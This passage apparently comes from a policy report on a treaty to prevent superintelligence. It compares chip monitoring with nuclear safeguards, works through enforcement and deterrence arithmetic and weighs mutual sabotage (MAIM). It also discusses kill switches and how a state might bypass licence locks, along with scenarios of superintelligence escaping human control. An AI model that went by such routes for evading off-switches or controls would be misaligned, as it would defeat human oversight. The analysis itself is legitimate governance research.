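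The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries would keep safer activities, such as research with small reactors. This would make inspection far simpler, because any enrichment plant in national hands would be illegal and inspectors would not need to prove what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead and would give everyone else a clear warning.

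Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators that no veto could block. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping the veto. It also objected to foreign ownership and inspection of part of its economy. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

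The two governments disagreed about who should give up an advantage first, but it isn't clear that a better sequence would have saved the plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme and had little reason to trust an authority in which American allies held most of the votes.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows part of the 1946 report. An unmonitored cluster of more than sixteen H100s would be illegal whatever it was computing, so inspectors who found one wouldn't have to prove what it was for. But governments and companies would still own the large declared data centres while inspectors monitored them, an arrangement the 1946 report rejected. To follow the report fully, the treaty would have to give an international body ownership of those data centres and probably the chip factories too. It would also have to spread them across more countries, since most of the world's AI chips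 are in the United States.

Later history partly contradicts the report. The NPT left nuclear plants in national hands, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Safeguards weren't the only reason, since American protection also reduced many allies' need for a bomb. Inspection without ownership seems to have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but hasn't stopped it.

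### Which tools would transfer?

Krawec avoids the argument over whether AI needs its own IAEA and looks at the agency's methods one at a time. Her study lists 24 tools and looks for an equivalent of each in the development of models and the control of compute. It rates them by technical difficulty, the institutions they need, who would support them and how soon they could start. She works through three examples:

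| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information, refreshed twice a day | A public database of model releases, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the rules require | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as incidents, outside audits and results of attempts to break their models' safeguards | Medium |
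| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the chips, memory, servers and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission. At the IAEA, software searches for keywords and tags each item by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting its mistakes. Voluntary reporting needs cooperation from companies, which already publish some information about each new model. A compulsory hardware list needs a body with the power to demand it.

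The three ratings don't show how useful the tools would be to a treaty. A public database might have helped outsiders notice that North Korea was expanding a known site, but it would not reveal how much compute a secret training run had used. The hardware list would matter far more. Krawec rates it low because no such authority exists yet, not because counting servers is especially hard, and a treaty would mostly remove this obstacle. Krawec's most useful lesson for an AI regime may be to compare the three streams, since a sales record or a satellite image could contradict a false hardware list.

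### Uranium and chips

Nuclear inspectors also have physical advantages that no treaty could give their AI counterparts.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Gives off radiation and leaves particles behind | Power use and heat, which are hard to notice at a small site; no lasting trace |
| Civilian use | Mainly power, medicine and research; power reactors mostly use uranium too weak for a bomb | Throughout the economy; the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work |
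| Holders | States and licensed operators, at over 1,400 facilities that the agency covered in 2025 | Five companies held 71% of compute at the end of 2025; many small owners held the rest |
| Amount needed | Nearly fixed by physics | Falls as algorithms improve, perhaps threefold a year or much faster |
| Breakout time | Days to a year to convert material, longer if the state must first build plants | Hours to pass a low training limit at a large site; unknown for superintelligence |
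| Tolerance for failure | Nine states have bombs and the NPT survives | Perhaps none |

The most important physical difference between plutonium and training compute is how far the required amount can fall. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and safeguards today define a "significant quantity" as 8 kg, which includes manufacturing losses. Skilled designers can use less, but no discovery will let someone make a nuclear bomb from a few grams. If the plutonium requirement fell threefold each year, as it does for training compute, 8 kg would shrink to about 33 grams in five years, and inspectors would have to search every university laboratory.

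A dust sample can show that someone handled uranium in a room years ago. Chips leave no comparable trace of a training run once they have been removed from the building, so an inspector who arrives late has to rely on records. In other ways, chips are easier to monitor. For example, they can cryptographically sign records of the computations they run, although this helps only if inspectors can trust the hardware.

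Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb. For some dangerous changes to an AI system, the warning time might be hours, minutes or seconds, although he thinks the most dangerous activities could still take months. The IAEA's procedures are far too slow to respond within hours. Fifteen months between a finding and a referral would be too long even for the largest training runs, most of which take months.

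### A treaty that can afford to fail

The NPT has survived India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea getting nuclear weapons. Each new arsenal made the world more dangerous, but nuclear-armed states can deter each other, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The NPT's remaining members still had good reasons to comply. By contrast, an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no one able to repair a compute treaty afterwards.

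The NPT also restricts the strongest states least. The United States and the Soviet Union could support it easily because it preserved their arsenals while keeping bombs from others. A ban on superintelligence would bind the countries closest to building it, which are also the countries the regime would rely on to punish violators. If the United States or China broke the ban, enforcement would depend on the violator helping to punish itself. An AI treaty modelled directly on the NPT would let those two countries keep developing superintelligence while barring everyone else, which would defeat its purpose.

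In one respect, the AI treaty might be easier to sustain. Some governments want nuclear weapons, but hardly any government wants an AI that nobody can control. Brundage expects this shared interest to make basic safety rules possible. A government might still be tempted to cheat if it wanted a *controlled* superintelligence and wrongly believed it could build one.

### Are chips easier to control than uranium?

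Brundage thinks the supply chain for AI chips is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. It relies on two companies without equivalents, TSMC and ASML, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and Pakistan and North Korea built enrichment plants despite determined foreign opposition. No country can yet make the most advanced AI chips alone.

Time also helps chip inspectors more than it helps nuclear inspectors. Plutonium-239, the kind used in bombs, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a hidden stock would stay dangerous for millennia. Chips break, and a hidden cluster needs spare parts. If governments stopped the production of new AI chips, the number left to find would fall over time.

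These advantages help control future chips. They help less with the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold, or with Chinese factories that foreign suppliers can't monitor. Brundage himself expects tracking to get much harder beyond the ten largest data centres, and harder still among the top 100 or 1,000. He also doubts that inspectors could easily tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature. Similarly, American and Israeli officials broadly agreed about Iran's enrichment but disagreed about whether it had decided to build a bomb. Brundage hopes that AI auditors could help check details such as safety features, but says nobody knows how well they would work.

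Brundage is probably right as long as a dangerous run takes tens of thousands of chips, which a state without its own chip industry would struggle to acquire secretly. If better methods reduce the number to a few dozen, a violator could collect them from old servers, and control over TSMC and ASML would come too late to stop this.

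## Who would stop a state that cheats or leaves?

Nuclear inspectors leave punishment to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues' draft sets out a quicker procedure that ends in the use of force.

A government with a complaint would send it to the accused state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. (The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, allows ten days.) If the explanation wasn't good enough, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site. The accused state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most twenty such visits a year. If the Council then found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend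 what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. Except in an emergency, governments would first have to try milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could attack the project without the Executive Council's permission, but the Council would review the attack afterwards. The attacking member would have to announce its target and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

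### Four kinds of violator

A private group is the easiest to stop, because the government where it works can send the police. The draft requires every member to set penalties harsh enough to deter, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Diplomacy and sanctions matter only if the host government is unwilling or too weak to act. But the threat of prison does little to deter people nobody can find, and hiding gets easier as the work requires fewer chips.

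Members would first offer a small state outside the treaty reasons to join, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If it refused, they would cut off its supply of AI chips and the equipment for making them. The earlier text published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let only members own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under that text, members would also presume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to prove what the outsider intended.

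With the United States and China on the same side, every step against a state that cheats or leaves is credible, including military force. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The legal case for force is weaker, because the draft treaty appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and building a data centre isn't an armed attack. The threat of force also stops being credible if the state has nuclear weapons, as North Korea does, or an ally willing to use them on its behalf.

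If a member state runs a covert programme, the main difficulty is proving it. Another government may know about the programme from a spy or an intercepted message that it can't publish, and since the 2003 war in Iraq other governments have had good reason to ask for more evidence. To get better evidence, the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Once inspectors have seen the hidden chips, sanctions and even seizure are credible threats against most countries. Before that, a strike might destroy a legitimate data centre and give a government that was complying a reason to leave the treaty.

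The procedure works much less well if the secret programme is American or Chinese. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could veto a visit to its own territory. (The earlier text requires only a majority.) The other superpower would then have to decide alone whether to act, based on evidence that its rival denied.

A great power that leaves openly is the hardest case. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would, under supervision, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. Afterwards, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. A state leaving to build superintelligence would keep its chips, and nobody could take them without a war, though a state leaving for some other reason might conceivably comply.

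The milder measures are weak too. Export controls would slow China down but hardly affect the United States, which already has most of the chips. Sanctions on either country would also hurt the countries imposing them, and both China and the United States have a veto in the Security Council. The remaining option is to strike a nuclear-armed state. Notes to the earlier text defend even this by comparing the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a "mass thermonuclear exchange". A government that believed this might risk nuclear war if it were certain that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence.

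If both superpowers feared superintelligence, neither would want to leave the treaty. The threat of war matters most when their beliefs diverge, perhaps because a new leader in one country thinks superintelligence can be controlled while the other country is still terrified of it. The new leader may then doubt that anyone would start a war over something he considers safe.

### When cheating doesn't pay

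Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats successfully. Other governments catch it in time with probability q, and it then suffers a cost C. If honesty is worth zero, the average value of cheating is

(1 − q)G − qC

This is negative, so the threat deters a state that goes by averages, when

q / (1 − q) > G / C

If a state would gain as much from cheating successfully as it would lose from being caught, deterring it requires a more than 50 per cent chance of catching it before its project succeeds. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to be more than 91 per cent, and if it is a hundred times the loss, more than 99 per cent.

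Sabotage alone may be a weak deterrent. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), quotes a RAND team led by Iskander Rehman, which pointed out that a state that gives up its AI programme voluntarily loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed. So a state may as well try. If it would lose a $100 billion project but values success at $10 trillion, deterring it requires a 99 per cent chance that the project will be stopped. Adding $900 billion of sanctions and other punishment would lower this to 91 per cent.

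Superintelligence could make G enormous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that make its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is less sure that an early superintelligence could do that to nuclear arsenals, because governments can isolate their nuclear control systems from outside networks. Even a very successful attack, he argues, might leave dozens of warheads ready for use. If he is right, G would be smaller but would still include a huge economic lead.

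A state that expects the result to be uncontrolled has nothing to gain from breaking the treaty. Suppose a government considers losing control ten times as bad as success is good. It then expects a gain only if it is more than 91 per cent confident of keeping control. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected gain is 0.95G − 0.05 × 10G, or 0.45G. If G is ten times C, an 82 per cent chance of being caught is then enough to deter the state, compared with 91 per cent if it were certain of keeping control. At 99 per cent confidence, the chance needs to be about 90 per cent. These figures depend on the government's own confidence, justified or not, so good evidence that nobody can control superintelligence would lower the chance of detection needed to deter it.

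Fear of a rival, by contrast, can push a government to cheat. RAND compares the race between the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side may rush ahead because it can't trust the other to hold back. In the calculation above, honesty was worth zero, but a government that thinks its rival is probably cheating expects to lose by staying honest. If that loss is greater than C, cheating looks better even if the government is certain of getting caught, and better detection won't deter it. Punishment therefore can't substitute for inspections that reassure honest states.

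### Acting in time

Deterrence also requires that

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time

Under the draft's ordinary procedure, the first two steps could easily take a week. The accused state has five days to explain, inspectors may wait another day to get in, and the Council then has to agree on what they found.

Nobody knows the breakout time for superintelligence, so the table uses the invented figure of 10²⁸ FLOP from earlier. It also shows the results if better methods cut that figure a hundredfold, which would take about four years at the draft's assumed rate of progress. The table assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed. The first three cluster sizes are also invented, and the last two are roughly what China and the United States had at the end of 2025.

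| Violator | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁸ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private group | 1,000 | 800 years | 8 years |
| Small state outside the treaty | 20,000 | 40 years | 5 months |
| Covert programme in a member state | 200,000 | 4 years | 2 weeks |
| China, leaving openly | 2 million | 5 months | 35 hours |
| United States, leaving openly | 14 million | 3 weeks | 5 hours |

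The times in the last two rows are too short, because no country could yet use all its chips on one model. Even so, the two violators that are hardest to punish would give the least warning, and those that are easiest to punish would give the most. If a great power left openly, the other governments would know almost immediately, but they could take months to decide whether to risk a nuclear war.

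Automated AI research could make breakout faster still. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, thinks it could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years. The draft's deadlines are short enough for that slower timeline, but if Abecassis is right, governments would have to settle their response in advance, as they would for a missile attack, and a false alarm would then be far more dangerous.

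### Enforcement by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think that rival states would stop each other without a central authority. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the Meta executive quoted earlier on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence.

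They argue that a great power would not let a rival build something that could dominate it or escape everyone's control. It would spy on the project and then sabotage it, at first secretly. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that expected all this would see little point in starting. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but MAIM relies on the threat of wrecking the project before it succeeds, so it can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible for the sabotage.

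Hendrycks and colleagues present this stand-off partly as a description of how states will behave anyway and partly as a policy. They would have states make it safer by agreeing on the order of escalation, keeping data centres away from cities and letting each side see more of what the other is doing. They would also have states keep AI chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

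Critics most often object to the lack of a clear red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) answers that companies hand over research to AI gradually, so a state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time it had obviously crossed the line, there might be very little time left.

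Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is weak, because a rival gains little by blacking out American cities in peacetime but might gain a great deal from superintelligence. Their stronger argument is that early, minor sabotage can itself show a rival which activities will draw a response. This would at least reduce the risk that a state unknowingly provokes a major attack.

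Even a precise line is useless if rivals can't see when someone crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* addresses this problem, and MIRI finds the original proposal circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it is a reason to end the race and doesn't make the threat more effective.

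MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay AI projects. After an attack, developers can restore the last good snapshot of their model. Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

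Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a state that is determined to race, but they say the threats would push it towards less risky methods, force it to spend money on protection and show everyone else what it intended. This is a reasonable way to buy time. They aim to hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a system with better verification. A treaty meant to last indefinitely would need the sabotage to keep succeeding for as long as anyone kept trying to build superintelligence.

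Another objection is that states can protect their data centres by burying them, spreading the work across many sites or improving their computer security. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, since the largest sites are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and a company that stopped to fortify itself would fall behind. But a government with several years to prepare might accept the delay and expense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and every crisis would begin near the highest level of escalation.

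For this reason, Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to have the strongest possible cybersecurity. Good defences would keep out rival states' spies and saboteurs. But weak defences also let in thieves, and stolen models are among the hardest problems for a compute treaty to deal with.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND strategists Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose the opposite approach, which is to make the American AI industry more resilient so that attacking it would achieve less. They draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their plan might well make war less likely, but it is also meant to keep American AI progress going. That is a serious drawback for a treaty, because an industry that can survive a rival's attack can also survive one by the treaty's enforcers.

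Much of this criticism stems from a fear of war. China might reasonably expect heavy retaliation for a missile strike on an American data centre, and Delaney notes that AI facilities are so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that even a limited attack could look like the start of a larger one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that an agreed escalation ladder gives both sides more chances to stop. They also regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence, though the state under attack is unlikely to agree. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

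Delaney has estimated the chance that MAIM would work, with China as the threatened state. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, it would attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but even if the combined chance were twice as high, a treaty that had to work every time couldn't rely on MAIM alone.

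A treaty would fix some of these problems. A limit on training compute or on unmonitored chips is a much clearer red line than automated research, and it comes much earlier. MIRI recommends moving the line back to chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors could also tell an honest rival's data centre from a dangerous one before anybody fired at it. But if the violator is a nuclear-armed great power, the draft treaty still ultimately depends on the same threat as MAIM, and putting that threat in writing doesn't make it safer.

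### Keeping the chips or scrapping them

Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in use, which they admit could make breakout dangerously quick. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need "a decade or more" to rebuild. It would also need large factories and specialised machines, which are hard to hide.

Giving up the chips would be very expensive. At $30,000 each, 20 million H100s would cost $600 billion. This overstates the value of the stock at the end of 2025, since newer chips offer more computing power for the money, but there may be three times as much computing power today. People would also lose most of the AI services that run on those chips, including the ones everybody agrees are harmless. Scher and colleagues kept the chips in their proposal because they wanted a treaty that governments might sign.

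Scrapping the declared chips would do little to slow a covert programme that already had 200,000 hidden ones. The programme would lose its cover and, in time, its source of spare parts, but the four years in the table would stay about the same. Scrapping them would help most against a superpower that leaves openly, where punishment is least credible. Other governments would have years to negotiate, apply sanctions or wait for a change of leader, instead of having to choose between war and surrender within weeks.

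Governments could also scrap most of their chips. If the United States gave up 99 per cent of its 2025 stock, the remaining 140,000 H100-equivalents would take almost six years to perform 10²⁸ FLOP, which the full stock could do in three weeks. But this would work only if the chip factories closed as well, because in late 2025 Nvidia alone was selling another 140,000 H100-equivalents every four or five days.

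Scher and colleagues mention some cheaper ways to make leaving harder. The two superpowers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or they could keep the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches. Another option is the licence lock described earlier, which CNAS proposed in 2024. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that versions of this technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A great power preparing to leave would have its best engineers working on bypassing the locks, on machines in its own territory, before it announced its departure.

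## Would the regime be a singleton?

A body that could stop the United States or China from leaving the treaty and racing for superintelligence would have to be stronger than either of them. Even a mild dialogue on AI led the White House's science adviser to warn against "a globalist scheme of control". Whether the regime would be such a scheme depends on what it could make its strongest members do.

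### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a world government, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom also counts a set of values that everyone came to share, because he uses "agency" broadly enough to include the values together with the people who hold them.

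His example closest to a treaty is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other, outsiders do better by joining, so the code can spread to everyone without anybody in charge. To count as a singleton, it must also be prescriptive enough to coordinate world society's behaviour towards some goal.

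The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted works partly like this. Members deny AI chips to outsiders and offer AI infrastructure to countries that join, and everyone watches everyone else. But the treaty's code would cover one subject, and Bostrom doesn't say how many a code must cover. He does say that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and he lists four:

- dangerous arms races
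- a wasteful race to colonise space
- extreme inequality, for instance after one state gains a decisive technological lead
- evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes

A successful AI treaty would end one arms race and block one route to extreme inequality, but it would not address the other problems on the list.

### Testing the draft

A sovereign has the final say over everyone in a territory, whereas a single-issue authority has the final say on one subject and no say on others. The medieval Catholic Church was partly a single-issue authority. It collected tithes across Europe and ruled on who was lawfully married, but the kings whose subjects paid the tithes still went to war with each other. The table compares these two kinds of authority with a singleton and with the MIRI draft.

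| Test | Sovereign | Singleton | Single-issue authority | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say? | One authority, in one territory | One agency, over the whole world | One body, on one subject | The United States and China, on AI, when they agree |
| Can it defeat threats to its existence? | Usually, within its borders | Yes, all of them | Only with its members' help | No; either power can leave with twelve months' notice |
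| Can it tax? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps a fee for its own work | Council members pay contributions on a scale they set themselves |
| Can it allocate territory? | Yes, within its borders | Yes | No | No, but it can make countries move AI chips to fewer sites |
| Does it have its own force? | Yes | It needs some means of enforcement, not necessarily an army | Usually not | No; members use their own police and armies |

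On paper, then, the regime is a single-issue authority run by two countries. It lacks the first of Bostrom's powers and has very little of the second. Brazil would see it differently, because it could neither veto nor safely ignore a decision that the United States and China both supported.

A regime that prevented superintelligence indefinitely would have to do better than the draft on the second row of the table. It would have to survive every attempt to overthrow it, either because nobody strong enough ever tried or because it could defeat anyone who did. Only the ability to defeat any challenger counts as Bostrom's first power.

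A regime with that power would also find it hard to confine itself to AI. If it could seize chips from any country, a government that resented this could build bunkers, air defences and a larger army. To stay supreme, the regime would have to limit those as well, and so make decisions about national defence.

### The enforcement dilemma

The problem can be put in four steps:

1. The United States or China may one day want to break the ban badly enough to try.
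2. The regime will either be able to stop it or not.
3. If it can, it can overrule the strongest states in the world on something they consider vital, and it resembles a singleton.
4. If it can't, prevention depends on the strongest states continuing to cooperate, which nobody can guarantee.

MIRI's two texts differ on whether the Council has legal authority over the two countries. The later draft requires consensus, so the Council can't overrule either country. Under the earlier text, the fifteen-member Council could outvote both by thirteen to two, but it would lack the force to stop an American training run.

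The argument is weakest in its use of the word "guarantee", because a singleton could also fail if its inspectors missed a cluster or took bribes. A fair comparison would therefore be between each arrangement's chance of failure, and a loose arrangement with a very low chance might be preferable to a world authority with a slightly lower one.

The second step also overlooks the possibility that a regime might be too weak to overrule all its members together but strong enough to restrain any one of them, if the others always combined against a violator. The other countries couldn't outmatch the United States in computing power, because it has most of the world's AI chips, so they would need some other way to restrain it.

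### Restraint with no one above

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney describes how such an order could work. He argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains anybody, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. He places "negarchy" between the two, as an order in which the members restrain one another and no one has authority over all of them.

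One of his main examples is the United States from 1787 to the Civil War. The states gave up the right to wage war on their own but kept their militias. The federal government had a small army, and the Constitution divided its powers so that no one could easily take control of the whole. An AI treaty could copy this by giving each great power some physical control over the other's data centres, such as the joint off-switches described earlier. Mutual sabotage is a cruder version that relies on threats.

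The end of the American example is less encouraging. When the Southern states seceded in 1861 over an interest they considered vital, the federal government brought them back with an enormous army rather than through mutual restraint. The system had lasted about seventy years among states with a common language and similar laws, and it survived its greatest strain by becoming more hierarchical.

Arms control treaties have no outside enforcer either. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), states generally rely on reciprocity, so if one side breaks the limits, the other stops observing them too. That threat is a weak deterrent to a race to superintelligence, because a second racer makes disaster more likely for both. Retaliation may also come too late. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that governments can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but a state that secretly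 used AI to speed up its AI research might become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions.

A more hopeful argument is that most countries would comply because they feared uncontrolled superintelligence, leaving little need for enforcement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. If political leaders shared an understanding of the danger and acted rationally, the treaty would be unlikely to need enforcement.

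Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose that a country scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back and R is the value of racing alone, holding back is better when

10p > Rp + 2(1 − p)

which is the same as p > 2/(12 − R), as long as R is below 12.

| Value of racing alone (R) | Confidence in the rival needed before holding back pays |
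|---|---|
| 6 | 33% |
| 9 | 67% |
| 9.5 | 80% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

In the first three rows, good inspections could sustain the treaty without any punishment, because they only have to reassure each side. In the last row, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival was honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how RAND described the same rivalry. The two analyses differ on R, which depends mostly on whether leaders think they could control what they built.

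History offers little evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. As Shulman and Armstrong note, the episode therefore reveals little about that choice. *The Manhattan Trap* may be right about leaders who share its view of the danger, but a treaty that relied on fear would work only if every future leader of both countries shared that view. It would still need police to deal with private groups.

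### When Washington and Beijing disagree

Under the MIRI draft, the two great powers would restrain each other partly through vetoes. Not every veto makes the world safer.

| Decision | Who must agree | If they disagree | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a permitted run above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The run doesn't start | Safer |
| Raise a training limit | Both governments | The limit stays | Safer |
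| Keep an emergency cut in a limit beyond thirty days | Both governments | The limit goes back up | Riskier |
| Search a suspected site | Both governments | Nobody goes in | Riskier |
| Adopt a budget | Both governments | There is no new budget | Riskier |
| Replace the head of the technical staff | Both governments | The post stays empty, or an unwanted head stays on | Riskier |
| Attack a suspected superintelligence project | Nobody else | Either can act alone | Depends on the evidence |

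A long quarrel would therefore stop legal AI work more reliably than illegal work, since only honest developers ask for permission. It could also slowly disable the technical staff. Their head, the Director-General, can serve two four-year terms, but the Council must make each appointment. Council members also supply the regular budget, so either government could cripple the treaty without leaving it.

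Negotiators could fix part of this by letting either government lower a limit alone while requiring both to raise it. But then either could shut down the other's legal AI industry by setting the limit close to zero, and the other government would probably leave the treaty. Adding members to the Council wouldn't help as long as it decided by consensus, and majority voting would bring back the dilemma. The draft lets the Council invite other countries to its debates and show them sensitive information, but doesn't give them a vote.

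Scher and colleagues deliberately centralise only a few functions and expect the United States and China to verify and enforce the agreement in parallel. This makes the regime harder to paralyse, because the two governments would still have their own institutions if the shared ones stopped working. But in a serious dispute, the decisions would return to two rival governments, each acting on its own intelligence.

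The regime would be a singleton only while the United States and China agreed. Together, they could probably overrule any other country on AI, but if they disagreed, nobody would have the final say.

### The case for stronger powers

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a general argument for closing gaps like this one. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics or confiscating the world's glass would probably have failed, and many cities would have been destroyed.

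He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking even the most widely supported laws, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

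Bostrom thinks a world like this would need two new capacities. Preventive policing would let each state stop any individual or small group before it caused a catastrophe. Global governance would make states cooperate even when they had strong reasons not to. Preventing some dangers would require both. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country without adequate surveillance would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused surveillance because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

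At present, superintelligence is mainly a problem of governance between states, because training the most capable models takes industrial sites that inspectors can visit. If better algorithms let someone do the same work on a few chips, it would become a problem of policing individuals. Bostrom illustrates what that could require with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 per cent of its output. Combining a compute cap with limits on research is partly an attempt to avoid the need for such surveillance by keeping training at sites that can be inspected.

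Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of his remedies, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks those disadvantages are minor.

The published replies concentrate on his premises. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on an online forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. The essay's first objection matters less for AI than for biological weapons, since a careless developer could lose control of a superintelligence without wishing anybody harm. The second could even support a treaty, because if people can choose to stop developing a technology, they may not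 need the Panopticon.

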